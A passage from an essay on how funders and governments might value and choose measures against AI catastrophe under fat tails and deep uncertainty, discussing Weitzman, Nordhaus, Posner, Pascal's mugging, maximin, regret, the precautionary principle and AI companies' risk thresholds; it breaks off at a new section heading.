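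In his 2010 draft, Nordhaus shows that a fat tail alone is not enough to produce an infinite result. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a level c shrinks in proportion to c raised to the power a. The expected value of an extra dollar is then finite as long as a is greater than risk aversion. To estimate a, he looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found that a was about 4.2 for falls of more than about 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%.

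Nordhaus concludes that with an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 to give an infinite result. This seems to be a mistake, because the exponent in his graph is the slope of the cumulative distribution, which makes the threshold 3. With a risk aversion of 2, the result is finite for all his estimates, but for the worst disasters the margin is small and well within the statistical error. The estimates also come from wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, which other countries survived and could help to repair, so they are weak evidence of how bad an AI catastrophe could be.

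Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that people would give up almost anything to avoid zero consumption. Under this assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

Nordhaus's most useful point for a funder is that the theorem doesn't include policies. Even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite, the worst ones wouldn't affect the choice of policy if nothing could stop them. He suggests testing how much a decision depends on the tail. In his example, a planner deciding how far from a fault line to allow building works out the best distance while ignoring earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then repeats the calculation for one in 1,000 years, one in 10,000 and so on. If the distance stops changing much, the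 remaining tail doesn't matter to the decision. A funder could likewise rank AI measures first on catastrophes that kill up to a million people, then on those that kill up to 100 million, then on all of them.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that limiting losses or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity, but replied that the result then depends on exactly where and how the analyst does this. How much this choice matters depends on the tail. For example, an analyst might model losses as a power law with a minimum of $1 billion and count every loss above a cap as equal to the cap. If the exponent is 1, raising the cap from $100 trillion to $10 quadrillion raises the average loss from about $12.5 billion to $17 billion. If the exponent is 0.5, the same change raises the average tenfold, from about $630 billion to $6.3 trillion.

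Weitzman thought the theorem mattered least where people have plenty of data or a strong theory. Astronomers can track asteroids and count past collisions, so they can estimate the danger within narrow limits. We have neither plentiful data nor a strong theory for AI. By his criteria, the theorem should matter for AI as it does for climate change, though in 2009 he thought climate change was the more serious worry.

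### Does the theorem apply to extinction?

The theorem gives the value of extra consumption in a ruined future, such as a store of grain that could be priceless to the survivors of a catastrophe. Extra consumption is worth nothing if everyone is dead, so the theorem is a much stronger argument for preparing for disasters that leave people desperately poor than for paying to prevent extinction.

If only living people count, extinction also has a maximum cost. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A 1% chance of this adds a huge but finite $800 trillion to the expected loss. Since no larger loss is possible, the shape of the tail doesn't matter here either, and the funder only needs to know the probability of extinction.

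Counting future people raises the limit. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a legal study of whether a court could halt a particle collider, valued the lives of the 6 billion people then alive at $30 quadrillion. He then assumed a constant population for the 5 billion years until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and valued each year of life at $129,000. The total was $3.87 septillion (a septillion is 10^24), about 130 million times as much. Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary caps applies to any choice between these figures.

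Weitzman's floor also assumes that nothing is worse than death. Someone who fears that AI could trap people in lasting misery would need a different limit, and it is hard to see how they would measure it.

### A model of fat tails from AI

Most of this debate concerns the climate, where physical feedbacks such as methane escaping from thawing ground could make warming much worse than expected. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a mechanism that might produce fat tails in harm from AI. In its model, a single quantity controls how an AI system behaves, such as the computing power used in training, how independently the system acts, or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. The system is stable and the loss is zero until this quantity crosses a critical threshold, at which point the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be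 arbitrarily large.

If this is right, the chance of an extreme loss is closely tied to the chance of crossing the threshold, and a developer could control the tail risk by keeping the quantity well below the threshold. That would be very valuable, because one measure would prevent all the extreme outcomes. But Perrier has no data, and he says it is an open question what the quantity represents. He also assumes that there is no harm below the threshold and unlimited harm above it.

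The equations are inconsistent too. The general argument requires losses to be largest just past the threshold. Landing there would cause an extreme loss, so even modest random variation could produce a power law. In the worked example, however, the jump starts near zero and grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. An extreme loss then requires the quantity to go extremely far past the threshold, and losses follow a power law only if the quantity itself already does. The model is best read as a suggestion about what to look for. A sudden jump in harm can also occur without a fat tail. A system that caused either no damage or exactly $1 trillion of damage would have a threshold but no losses above $1 trillion.

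### Posner's collider calculation

Even without a fat tail, an uncertain input can decide the result of a calculation. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, tried to work out whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven was worth its risk of destroying the Earth. Johnson sets out Posner's calculation as an equation:

**net benefit = value of the research − cost of the collider − (probability of catastrophe × cost of extinction)**

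Posner valued the research at $2.1 billion over ten years and put the cost of building and running the collider at $1.7 billion, for a net benefit of $400 million. He assumed a one-in-10-million chance of catastrophe each year, or one in a million over the decade. For the cost of extinction, he multiplied $50,000 per life by 6 billion people and doubled the result to allow for future lives. This gave $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. The expected loss was therefore $500 million, which exceeded the net benefit by $100 million.

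Posner based his figure for the research on an assumed benefit of $250 million a year, which he admitted was arbitrary. He considered it far too generous, and wanted to show that the collider's costs would exceed its benefits even then. But an assumed benefit only 5% higher would have made the collider break even. The table changes one input at a time and keeps Posner's values for the others.

| Input changed | Net benefit |
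|---|---|
| none | −$0.1 billion |
| research worth $350 million a year | +$0.8 billion |
| chance of catastrophe of 2 in 100 million over the decade, the main limit from Dar and colleagues | +$0.39 billion |
| $5 million per life | −$49.6 billion |

Johnson changed two inputs at once, using $350 million a year for the research and $35,000 per life, and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion. He forgot to double the value of the lives as Posner had, but the net benefit is still about $950 million after correcting this. He concluded that cost-benefit analysis is not very informative in such cases.

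That is too pessimistic, because the same equation also gives the probability at which the decision changes. With Posner's other inputs, the collider's costs and benefits are equal when the chance of catastrophe over the decade is one in 1.25 million. His case against it therefore depended on the chance being one in a million rather than slightly lower, and nobody could know that. By contrast, a $1 billion AI measure that is worth buying at any risk above 0.01% would be a fairly safe choice for a funder who thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 10%.

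Posner valued a life at less than the figure of around $5 million from studies of dangerous jobs, because he thought people would demand disproportionately little to accept a very tiny risk. Johnson objected that an unlikely death is just as bad as a likely one. The equation already multiplies the loss by its probability, so lowering the value of a life as well counts the smallness of the risk twice.

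Johnson also tried treating extinction as an infinite loss. Physicists had written that another collider carried "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The expected loss is zero if they meant a probability of zero, but infinite if they meant one in a trillion.

### Pascal's mugging

Enormous stakes can dominate an expected value calculation even if they are finite. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for his victim's wallet and promises an immense reward in return. Suppose the victim thinks there is a one in 10^15 chance that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger promises 10^18 extra days of happy life, the expected gain is 1,000 days, which is worth far more than a wallet. If the victim still hesitates, the mugger can raise the offer.

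There are only two outcomes, and the average is finite and easy to calculate, so no fat tail is involved. One reply is that we should doubt larger promises more, so that the probability we assign falls at least as fast as the reward rises. This defeats many muggers, but it may not work for every gamble, especially one that depends on science rather than a stranger's honesty.

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it would give up any guaranteed benefit for any nonzero chance, however tiny, of a sufficiently large benefit. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how valuable an outcome can be is a fanatic in this sense. Someone who counts only the value of everyone alive, $80 quadrillion, is not a fanatic and would value a one in 10^18 chance of saving everyone at 8 cents.

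### Ignoring small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, people who accept every gamble with a high enough expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death. He considers the threshold a matter of personal judgement and sets his own at about one in 2 quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Buffon's threshold is one basis point, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal for AI safety grants.

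Ignoring outcomes below a probability cutoff conflicts with Weitzman's advice. He called such cutoffs arbitrary, and when a risk is fat-tailed, they remove the outcomes that contribute most to the average. What gets ignored also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. An analyst could split a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe into 1,000 scenarios, each with a one in 100,000 chance, and dismiss them all.

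Petra Kosonen, in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024), argues that people who ignore small chances can be led into a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. Suppose someone ignores chances below one in 100,000. They hold a ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding in a first draw, which would then give them a one in 1,000 chance of a vast prize. The overall chance is one in a million, so they treat the ticket as worthless and pay a small fee to swap it for one that gives a modest prize if the first draw succeeds. If it succeeds, the original ticket now has a one in 1,000 chance of the vast prize, which they no longer ignore, so they pay another fee to swap back. They end up with the ticket they started with, minus two fees. If the first draw fails, they have paid the first fee for nothing.

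They could avoid this by choosing a plan in advance and sticking to it. But they would then have to turn down an option they consider better when the time comes.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2024) shows that every alternative has an unattractive consequence. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. They can swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one that gives 99.9% of that chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 swaps the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10^21.

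Beckstead and Thomas call someone who makes every swap and approves of the result reckless. They call someone who stops at some point timid, because that person refuses a vastly greater reward to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining possibility is to approve of every single swap but prefer the first ticket to the last, which means denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Ignoring chances below a threshold is a timid rule. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a project with a chance just above it counts in full, while one with a chance just below it counts for nothing, even if it would save a million times as many people.

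Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). In his example, a donor can either save one life from malaria almost certainly, or fund speculative physics research that has a minuscule chance of making an astronomical number of happy lives possible. Choosing the research seems absurd, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse. For example, the ranking of two options may then depend on distant events that neither could affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt, and a donor might have to learn about those events before choosing a charity.

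These are strong arguments against any simple threshold, but fanaticism gives a funder very little practical help. Almost every measure has a remote chance of astronomical benefit and a remote chance of astronomical harm. If those chances dominate, the ranking will depend on the numbers for which there is the least evidence.

### One donor's share

Critics sometimes compare spending on AI safety to giving in to Pascal's mugger. If the chance of catastrophe is around 1%, as many forecasts suggest, the comparison fails for the risk itself, since people routinely insure against less likely events. The comparison is stronger for a single donation, which changes the probability very little. At $50 million per basis point, the price of measure A in the invented example that opened this subject, $1 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 in a million.

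Applying a threshold to this effect leads to inconsistent decisions. Suppose a foundation ignores any change in probability smaller than 1 in 100,000. It will reject ten separate $1 million grants that would each reduce the risk by 2 in a million. If the same researchers combine their applications into one $10 million request, the reduction is 2 in 100,000 and the foundation will consider it. The money, the work and the total reduction in risk are the same in both cases. With Buffon's threshold, the request would have to reach $50 million to be considered.

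The foundation could instead apply its threshold to the probability of the catastrophe. A 1% risk is far above one in 100,000, so any reduction in it would count, however small. This solves the problem with the grants but not the problem of how finely to divide the catastrophe into scenarios. In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023), Kosonen concludes that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat the case for protecting the far future. She is responding to the objection that individuals should ignore existential risk because each is so unlikely to make a difference. Many people acting together can still have a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe.

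### Wanting to make a difference

Many donors who don't ignore probabilities below some threshold would still hesitate to fund measures against unlikely catastrophes. A $1 million donation to a charity that saves one life for every $5,000 would save about 200 lives. The same donation might instead buy a 2 in a million reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. That would save 16,000 lives on average, but the donation would almost certainly make no difference. Someone who chooses the 200 lives for this reason is risk-averse about the difference they make.

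Ordinary risk aversion often has the opposite effect. Someone who is risk-averse about how the world turns out gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so they pay more to make extinction less likely. But people pay less if they are risk-averse about their own contribution, because they dislike the high chance of spending the money for nothing.

Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas argue in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024) that this second attitude conflicts with wanting the world to be better. It can lead a group to a result that is worse by the standards all its members share. Suppose a disaster will kill 1,000 people unless it is prevented, and there are 100 possible ways to prevent it, of which exactly one will work, but nobody knows which. Each of 100 donors can either fund a different one or save five people for certain. Funding one gives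 a donor a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, or ten on average, but a cautious donor will choose the certain five. If all the donors do this, they save 500 people, when they could have saved 1,000 for certain by funding all 100 methods.

The same attitude can make a single donor reject an improvement. Suppose a disaster will kill 1,000 people if a coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails. A policy would reverse this, so that nobody dies on heads, and would also reduce the toll on tails to 990. The world faces the same 50% chance of disaster with fewer deaths. But the policy has a 50% chance of causing 990 deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and a donor who is averse enough to making things worse will refuse it. (People may also object to causing deaths for other moral reasons, which this argument doesn't address.)

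A donor can avoid the group's mistake by asking what all the donors together should fund, then paying for part of it. If the price stayed at $50 million per basis point, 1,000 donors giving $1 million each would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 basis points, giving them a one in 500 chance of preventing it. Diminishing returns would probably make the reduction smaller.

A donor may still have a good reason to choose the 200 lives, because the price of a basis point is largely guesswork. If it is at the top of the published range, the health charity would save more lives even on average.

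## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of ten or more. This disagreement does not matter if a measure is worth funding under every credible estimate. If the best choice depends on which estimate is right, a funder needs some other rule for choosing, and different rules can lead to different measures even when everyone agrees on the facts.

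### Risk and deep uncertainty

A roulette player faces ordinary risk, because they can calculate the chance of each result from the wheel's layout. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished such cases from ones in which nobody can calculate a probability. Keynes later gave two examples of the second kind: the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years.

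*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty more broadly. It exists when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. All three apply to AI, including the last, because people disagree about how much future generations should matter.

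Probabilities are often partly known. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses "bounded uncertainty" for cases where people know that a probability lies between, say, 1% and 5%, but not where in that range. He thinks most regulatory problems involve either known probabilities or bounded uncertainty, and that completely unknown probabilities are rare. But he doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

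The probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown partly because it depends on decisions people have not yet made. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with fixed odds. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in the view that careful developers can make AI safe, but the point is sound, because anyone forecasting the risk must also forecast what companies and governments will do about it.

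If the uncertainty is bounded, checking both ends of the range may be enough. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, so the government should adopt it.

### An invented example with two estimates

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000, in arbitrary units. Some experts put the risk at 0.5% and others at 10%. A funder can do nothing, pay 3 for a light measure that removes a fifth of the risk, or pay 20 for a heavy measure that removes half. The total expected cost is the price of the measure plus the remaining expected loss. With the light measure and a 10% risk, for example, it is 3 + 80 = 83.

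| Option | Total cost if the risk is 0.5% | Total cost if the risk is 10% | Average, with a 5% weight on the high estimate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 100 | 9.75 | 30 |
| Light measure | 7 | 83 | 10.8 | 13 |
| Heavy measure | 22.5 | 70 | 24.9 | 17.5 |

The light measure costs 3 and prevents an expected loss of 1 on the low estimate and 20 on the high one, so checking both ends of the range does not settle whether it is worth its cost.

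A funder who maximises expected value averages the estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. With a 5% weight on the high estimate, the average risk is 0.975% and the best choice is to do nothing. If the weights are about right, someone who makes many such decisions this way will lose the least in the long run. The usual objection is that the weights are themselves guesses. Few people could say with confidence whether the high estimate should get a weight of 5% or 11%, yet at 11% the light measure becomes the best choice. Above about 54%, the heavy measure is best.

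Some people give every possibility equal weight, which would favour the light measure here. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, because not knowing the probabilities is no reason to think they are equal. The result also depends on how someone counts the possibilities. If a funder lists ten theories of how AI will develop, and only one implies a 10% risk, weighting the theories equally makes doing nothing narrowly the best choice.

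### Avoiding the worst case

Under the maximin rule, the funder chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. Here the worst case is a 10% risk, and the heavy measure has the lowest cost at that risk, so the funder buys it. The rule protects people who could not survive the worst case and have no good grounds for dismissing it. But because it ignores everything except the worst case, the funder would still buy the heavy measure at a price of 32 even if only one expert in a million believed the high estimate.

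The result also depends on what counts as the worst case. The comparison above uses the worst estimate of the risk. If the worst case is instead the catastrophe itself, the funder loses 1,000 with no measure, 1,003 with the light measure and 1,020 with the heavy one. Maximin then favours doing nothing, because no measure rules out the catastrophe. Phillips-Robins (2022) makes a similar point about pandemics in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI. Every policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome, so officials can't choose between policies by asking which one prevents it.

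### Minimising regret

Regret is the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost, given the true risk. If the risk is 10%, doing nothing costs 100 and the best option, the heavy measure, costs 70, so the regret of doing nothing is 30. A funder who follows the minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the light measure, with a largest regret of 13.

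The rule needs no probabilities, and it counts wasted money as well as harm. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a drastic measure that costs 55 and removes nine-tenths of the risk. On the high estimate its total cost is 65, which is now the lowest. The light measure's largest regret rises to 18, while the heavy measure's stays at 17.5. Under the rule, the funder should therefore switch from the light measure to the heavy one, even though the drastic measure has the largest regret.

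### Giving extra weight to the worst estimate

A person who is averse to ambiguity dislikes unknown probabilities more than known ones. One way to allow for this is to mix the average cost with the cost on the worst estimate:

**adjusted cost = (1 − a) × average cost + a × cost on the worst estimate**

The number a ranges from 0, for someone who uses only the average, to 1, for someone who uses maximin. If a is 0.2, the adjusted costs are 27.8 for doing nothing, 25.2 for the light measure and 33.9 for the heavy one, so the funder buys the light measure. This method uses what people know about the probabilities and leaves a margin for error. But it doesn't determine how large a should be, so two funders with the same evidence may choose differently.

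Aversion to ambiguity can also make people turn down a certain gain. Sunstein imagines an urn that holds 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. One bet on a single draw wins $1,100 if the ball is blue and loses $1,000 if it is green. A second bet on the same draw reverses the colours. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may refuse both bets, although together they guarantee a profit of $100.

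### Looking for robust measures

RAND recommends methods that test policies against many plausible futures to find one that does reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best one for a single forecast. In robust decision-making, the best-known of these methods, analysts look for the conditions under which a policy fails and then try to improve the policy. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the purpose is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

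In the example, the light measure is better than doing nothing if the risk is above 1.5%, and better than the heavy measure if the risk is below about 5.7%. The light measure's effectiveness is also uncertain. If the risk is 10%, the measure pays for itself even if it removes only 3% of the risk instead of 20%. If the risk is 0.5%, it would have to remove 60% of the risk to pay for itself, but the funder can lose at most 3 by buying it. A sensible plan might be to buy the light measure now and add the heavy one if new evidence puts the risk above, say, 7%.

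People have proposed this approach for AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post, recommends generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing thoroughly for the one to three most likely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say the United States should prioritize measures that would avert strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

The weakness is that someone has to decide which futures are plausible and what counts as doing well enough. These decisions can implicitly rely on the probabilities that the method was supposed to avoid. If the funder accepts any option that costs at most 15 more than the best one under each estimate, only the light measure qualifies. If the limit is 20, the heavy measure also qualifies, and the funder needs another reason to choose between them.

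### When Sunstein would use maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, asks readers to choose between two gambles with unknown odds. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nearly everyone should take the second. Gardiner takes three conditions for choosing this way from the philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the person cares little about the gains they give up, and the worst outcome of the rejected option is unacceptable. He adds a fourth condition, that the threat must be realistic.

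Sunstein replies that the argument is almost trivial under these conditions, because people should clearly pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. But real precautions usually cost much more, and a society facing a thousand potential catastrophes could spend everything it has on the first few, leaving nothing for hazards that are less terrible but 90% likely.

*Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but finds it attractive in four situations. In two of these, the worst case is either fairly likely or extraordinarily bad, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify eliminating it. The other two are fat tails and unknown probabilities. Sunstein (2024) adds that the rule makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's, neither option offers much larger gains, and following the rule does not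 itself cause very large losses.

Better security at an AI company could plausibly meet these conditions, since it costs little compared with the harm a stolen model might do. A permanent ban on advanced AI would fail them because it would give up what Sunstein describes as extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. For measures between these extremes, the possible gains and losses may both be enormous, and Sunstein admits that no simple rule works in the hardest cases. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable if the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

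Past uses of the rule are a reason to be cautious about it. Other writers applied similar reasoning to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein thinks those examples now look badly out of date.

### Putting numbers on catastrophes anyway

Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes unknown probabilities as a major blind spot in the cost-benefit analyses that US agencies have had to carry out since 1981. Phillips-Robins would still use these analyses, because he thinks deep uncertainty is incoherent for anyone who has to make a decision. Every choice, including doing nothing, is a bet on how likely the outcomes are. In the example above, a funder who does nothing is acting as if the average risk were below 1.5%.

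Sunstein answers that such bets reveal people's assumptions and don't show that anyone knows the odds. His two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers that imply probabilities, but the dogs can still face unknown odds. He is right that an implied probability isn't evidence, but calculating it is still useful, because a funder who would be embarrassed to defend "below 1.5%" in public has a reason to reconsider.

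Phillips-Robins uses the example of a new heart drug to show the problem with refusing to use numbers. The drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to the millions who would take it. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug, and Phillips-Robins considers that decision plainly wrong.

When a calculation depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss or benefit, he would require agencies to support the numbers with a convincing argument in words. This would catch some bad estimates, but it is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because a persuasive story about a catastrophe is subject to the same biases as a probability estimate. Phillips-Robins argues that precautionary intuitions are subject to these biases too.

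### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a common alternative to cost-benefit analysis in international law. Under the influential version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage must not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of full scientific certainty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the principle applies to the risk of human extinction from AI.

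The weak form of the principle permits a government to act before the evidence is conclusive. In a dispute over asbestos, for example, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a country setting health policy may rely in good faith on a qualified minority of scientists. A government that restricted AI could use a similar argument if another country challenged the restriction as a barrier to trade.

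Strong forms of the principle require governments to act, or put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something dangerous. Druzin and colleagues think AI developers should have to show that they fully understand the possible harms of a product before selling it. They concede that shifting the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to shift it in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

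Sunstein makes the standard objection to the strong forms in *The Paralyzing Principle*. Every option carries risks, so applying these forms consistently would forbid all of them, including doing nothing. If AI might either cure major diseases or destroy humanity, both building it and banning it could lead to terrible losses. The weak form avoids this problem because it only removes one excuse for inaction, so it gives little guidance to a funder who already wants to act. Phillips-Robins complains that even a flexible version amounts to saying "Do something!" when the hard part is choosing what to do.

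The Rio Declaration's reference to cost-effective measures helps when the probabilities are unknown. Druzin and colleagues stress that a cost-effectiveness test is different from a cost-benefit test. Testing cost-effectiveness means finding the cheapest way to reach a given target, while a cost-benefit analysis also requires judging whether the target is worth the cost. A government can therefore have a duty to take precautions against AI without first proving that the benefits exceed the costs.

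Cost-effectiveness is especially useful when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, because governments can often compare measures against the same risk without knowing how likely it is. The light measure in the example costs 0.15 for each percent of the risk it removes, and the heavy one costs 0.40, whether the risk is 0.5% or 10%. But the government can't decide from this comparison alone whether to remove a fifth of the risk or half of it, so it still needs some idea of the benefits. Druzin and colleagues cite earlier work by Sunstein to support doing without a cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks. In 2024, however, Sunstein recommended a rough one, based on the size of the possible gains and losses, even where nobody knows the probabilities.

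### Risk thresholds at AI companies

AI developers often use a different rule. They name capabilities that would make a model dangerous, test for them, and promise to take certain steps if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues call these promises if-then commitments. The rule is useful mainly because a developer can test whether a model can help design a weapon, even though nobody can test how likely someone is to use it to kill millions. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad test result when a profitable product is ready to release.

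*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who might misuse the model and how well others can defend themselves. Two equally capable models can cross the same threshold even if only a hundred vetted customers can use one and anyone can download the other.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds to a baseline, but they use different baselines. If each company compares its model with the most dangerous one already on the market, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any company breaking its own rule.

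A developer may continue work on a model that has crossed a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that says it will stop development if a model reaches the critical level and it cannot reduce the risk. Below that level, the developer weighs the risks against the benefits.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which is designed to find and exploit such flaws, and released it to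 a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI has held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

The companies can also change their thresholds. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026)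 cites a November report in the Financial Times that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

A company that can move a threshold as its models approach it is not really bound by it, though some revisions may reflect better evidence. Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block a release, or even training, if they consider the risk unacceptable.

Even a well-chosen risk threshold does not rank measures by efficiency. Suppose a model carries a risk of 5 basis points and its developer has to reduce this to 1. One safeguard costs $10 million and removes 4 basis points. Another costs $100 million and removes 4.5. Both meet the requirement, but the second costs about nine times as much per basis point. A third costs $1 million and removes 3. It doesn't meet the requirement on its own, but it is by far the cheapest per basis point and might remove a lot of risk if applied to several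 models just below the threshold. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI can't tell from a model crossing a threshold whether spending the same money on security would remove more risk.

### What information is worth

Before choosing a measure, a funder can sometimes pay to learn more about the risk. The most that this is worth is:

**value of information = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost if the funder can learn first**

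In the three-option example, doing nothing was the best choice with a 5% weight on the high estimate, at an expected cost of 9.75. Suppose a study could show for certain which estimate is right. The funder would do nothing if the low estimate were confirmed (a 95% chance), at a cost of 5, and would buy the heavy measure if the high one were confirmed (a 5% chance), at a total cost of 70. The expected cost would fall to 8.25, so the study is worth up to 1.5.

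Real studies are less reliable. If this one were right 80% of the time, a finding in favour of the high estimate would raise that estimate's probability from 5% to about 17%. That would justify the light measure but not the heavy one, and the study would be worth only 0.3. At 60% reliability, it would be worth nothing, because the funder would do nothing whatever the result. Research on the size of the risk is valuable to a funder only if it could change what they do, and it is worth most when the choice is close and the stakes are high. If the funder gave the two estimates equal weight, a perfectly reliable study would be worth 7.5.

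Information is also worth more if the funder, company or government can still act on it. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download, which it could never undo. Publishing would bring benefits of 100, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause a loss of 400. Publishing now is therefore worth 100 − 20 = 80 on average. Waiting a year would reduce the benefits to 90, but testing in that time would reveal the flaw if it exists, and the developer would then keep the model private. Waiting is worth 95% of 90, or 85.5, so it is the better choice. If the tests could reveal nothing, waiting would be worth only 70, so the case for keeping the option open depends on the developer learning something before it decides.

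### When waiting is the risky choice

Waiting to publish a dangerous model and waiting to protect against an existing danger can both look like caution, but only the first keeps people from being exposed to the danger while they learn more.

If the two estimates get equal weight, the light measure is the best immediate choice of the three options, with an expected cost of 45. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over ten years, and the measures cost the same whenever the funder buys them. If the funder waits one year for a perfectly reliable study before buying anything, the average cost falls to 40. If the study takes three years, the average is 45, the same as buying the light measure at once, and if it takes longer, waiting is worse. The funder could also buy the light measure now and add the heavy one if the study confirms the high estimate. With a three-year study, this lowers the average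 to 44.5.

Waiting is especially dangerous if the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Druzin and colleagues quote a representative of small island states who in 1991 rejected calls to wait for conclusive proof of climate change: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Waiting is also dangerous if a measure takes years to prepare, or if people are about to make a choice they can't reverse. Officials should ideally compare the harm from delay with the value of what they would learn. But Sunstein notes that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes this comparison difficult.

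Anthropic's recent delay was the safer kind, because the company held back its own work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he considers six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends partly on whether competitors use the time to take the same precautions or to catch up.

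## Why catastrophes cannot be ranked one at a time

Cost-benefit analyses usually deal with one catastrophe at a time. Jones's model of AI safety spending, for example, includes only the danger from AI. But AI, pandemics and nuclear war threaten the same people, and the value of removing one danger depends on which others remain. Averting one catastrophe can mean that another is no longer worth averting if both would leave people poorer, but it makes averting the others more valuable if any of them would kill everyone.

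### Two catastrophes that halve consumption

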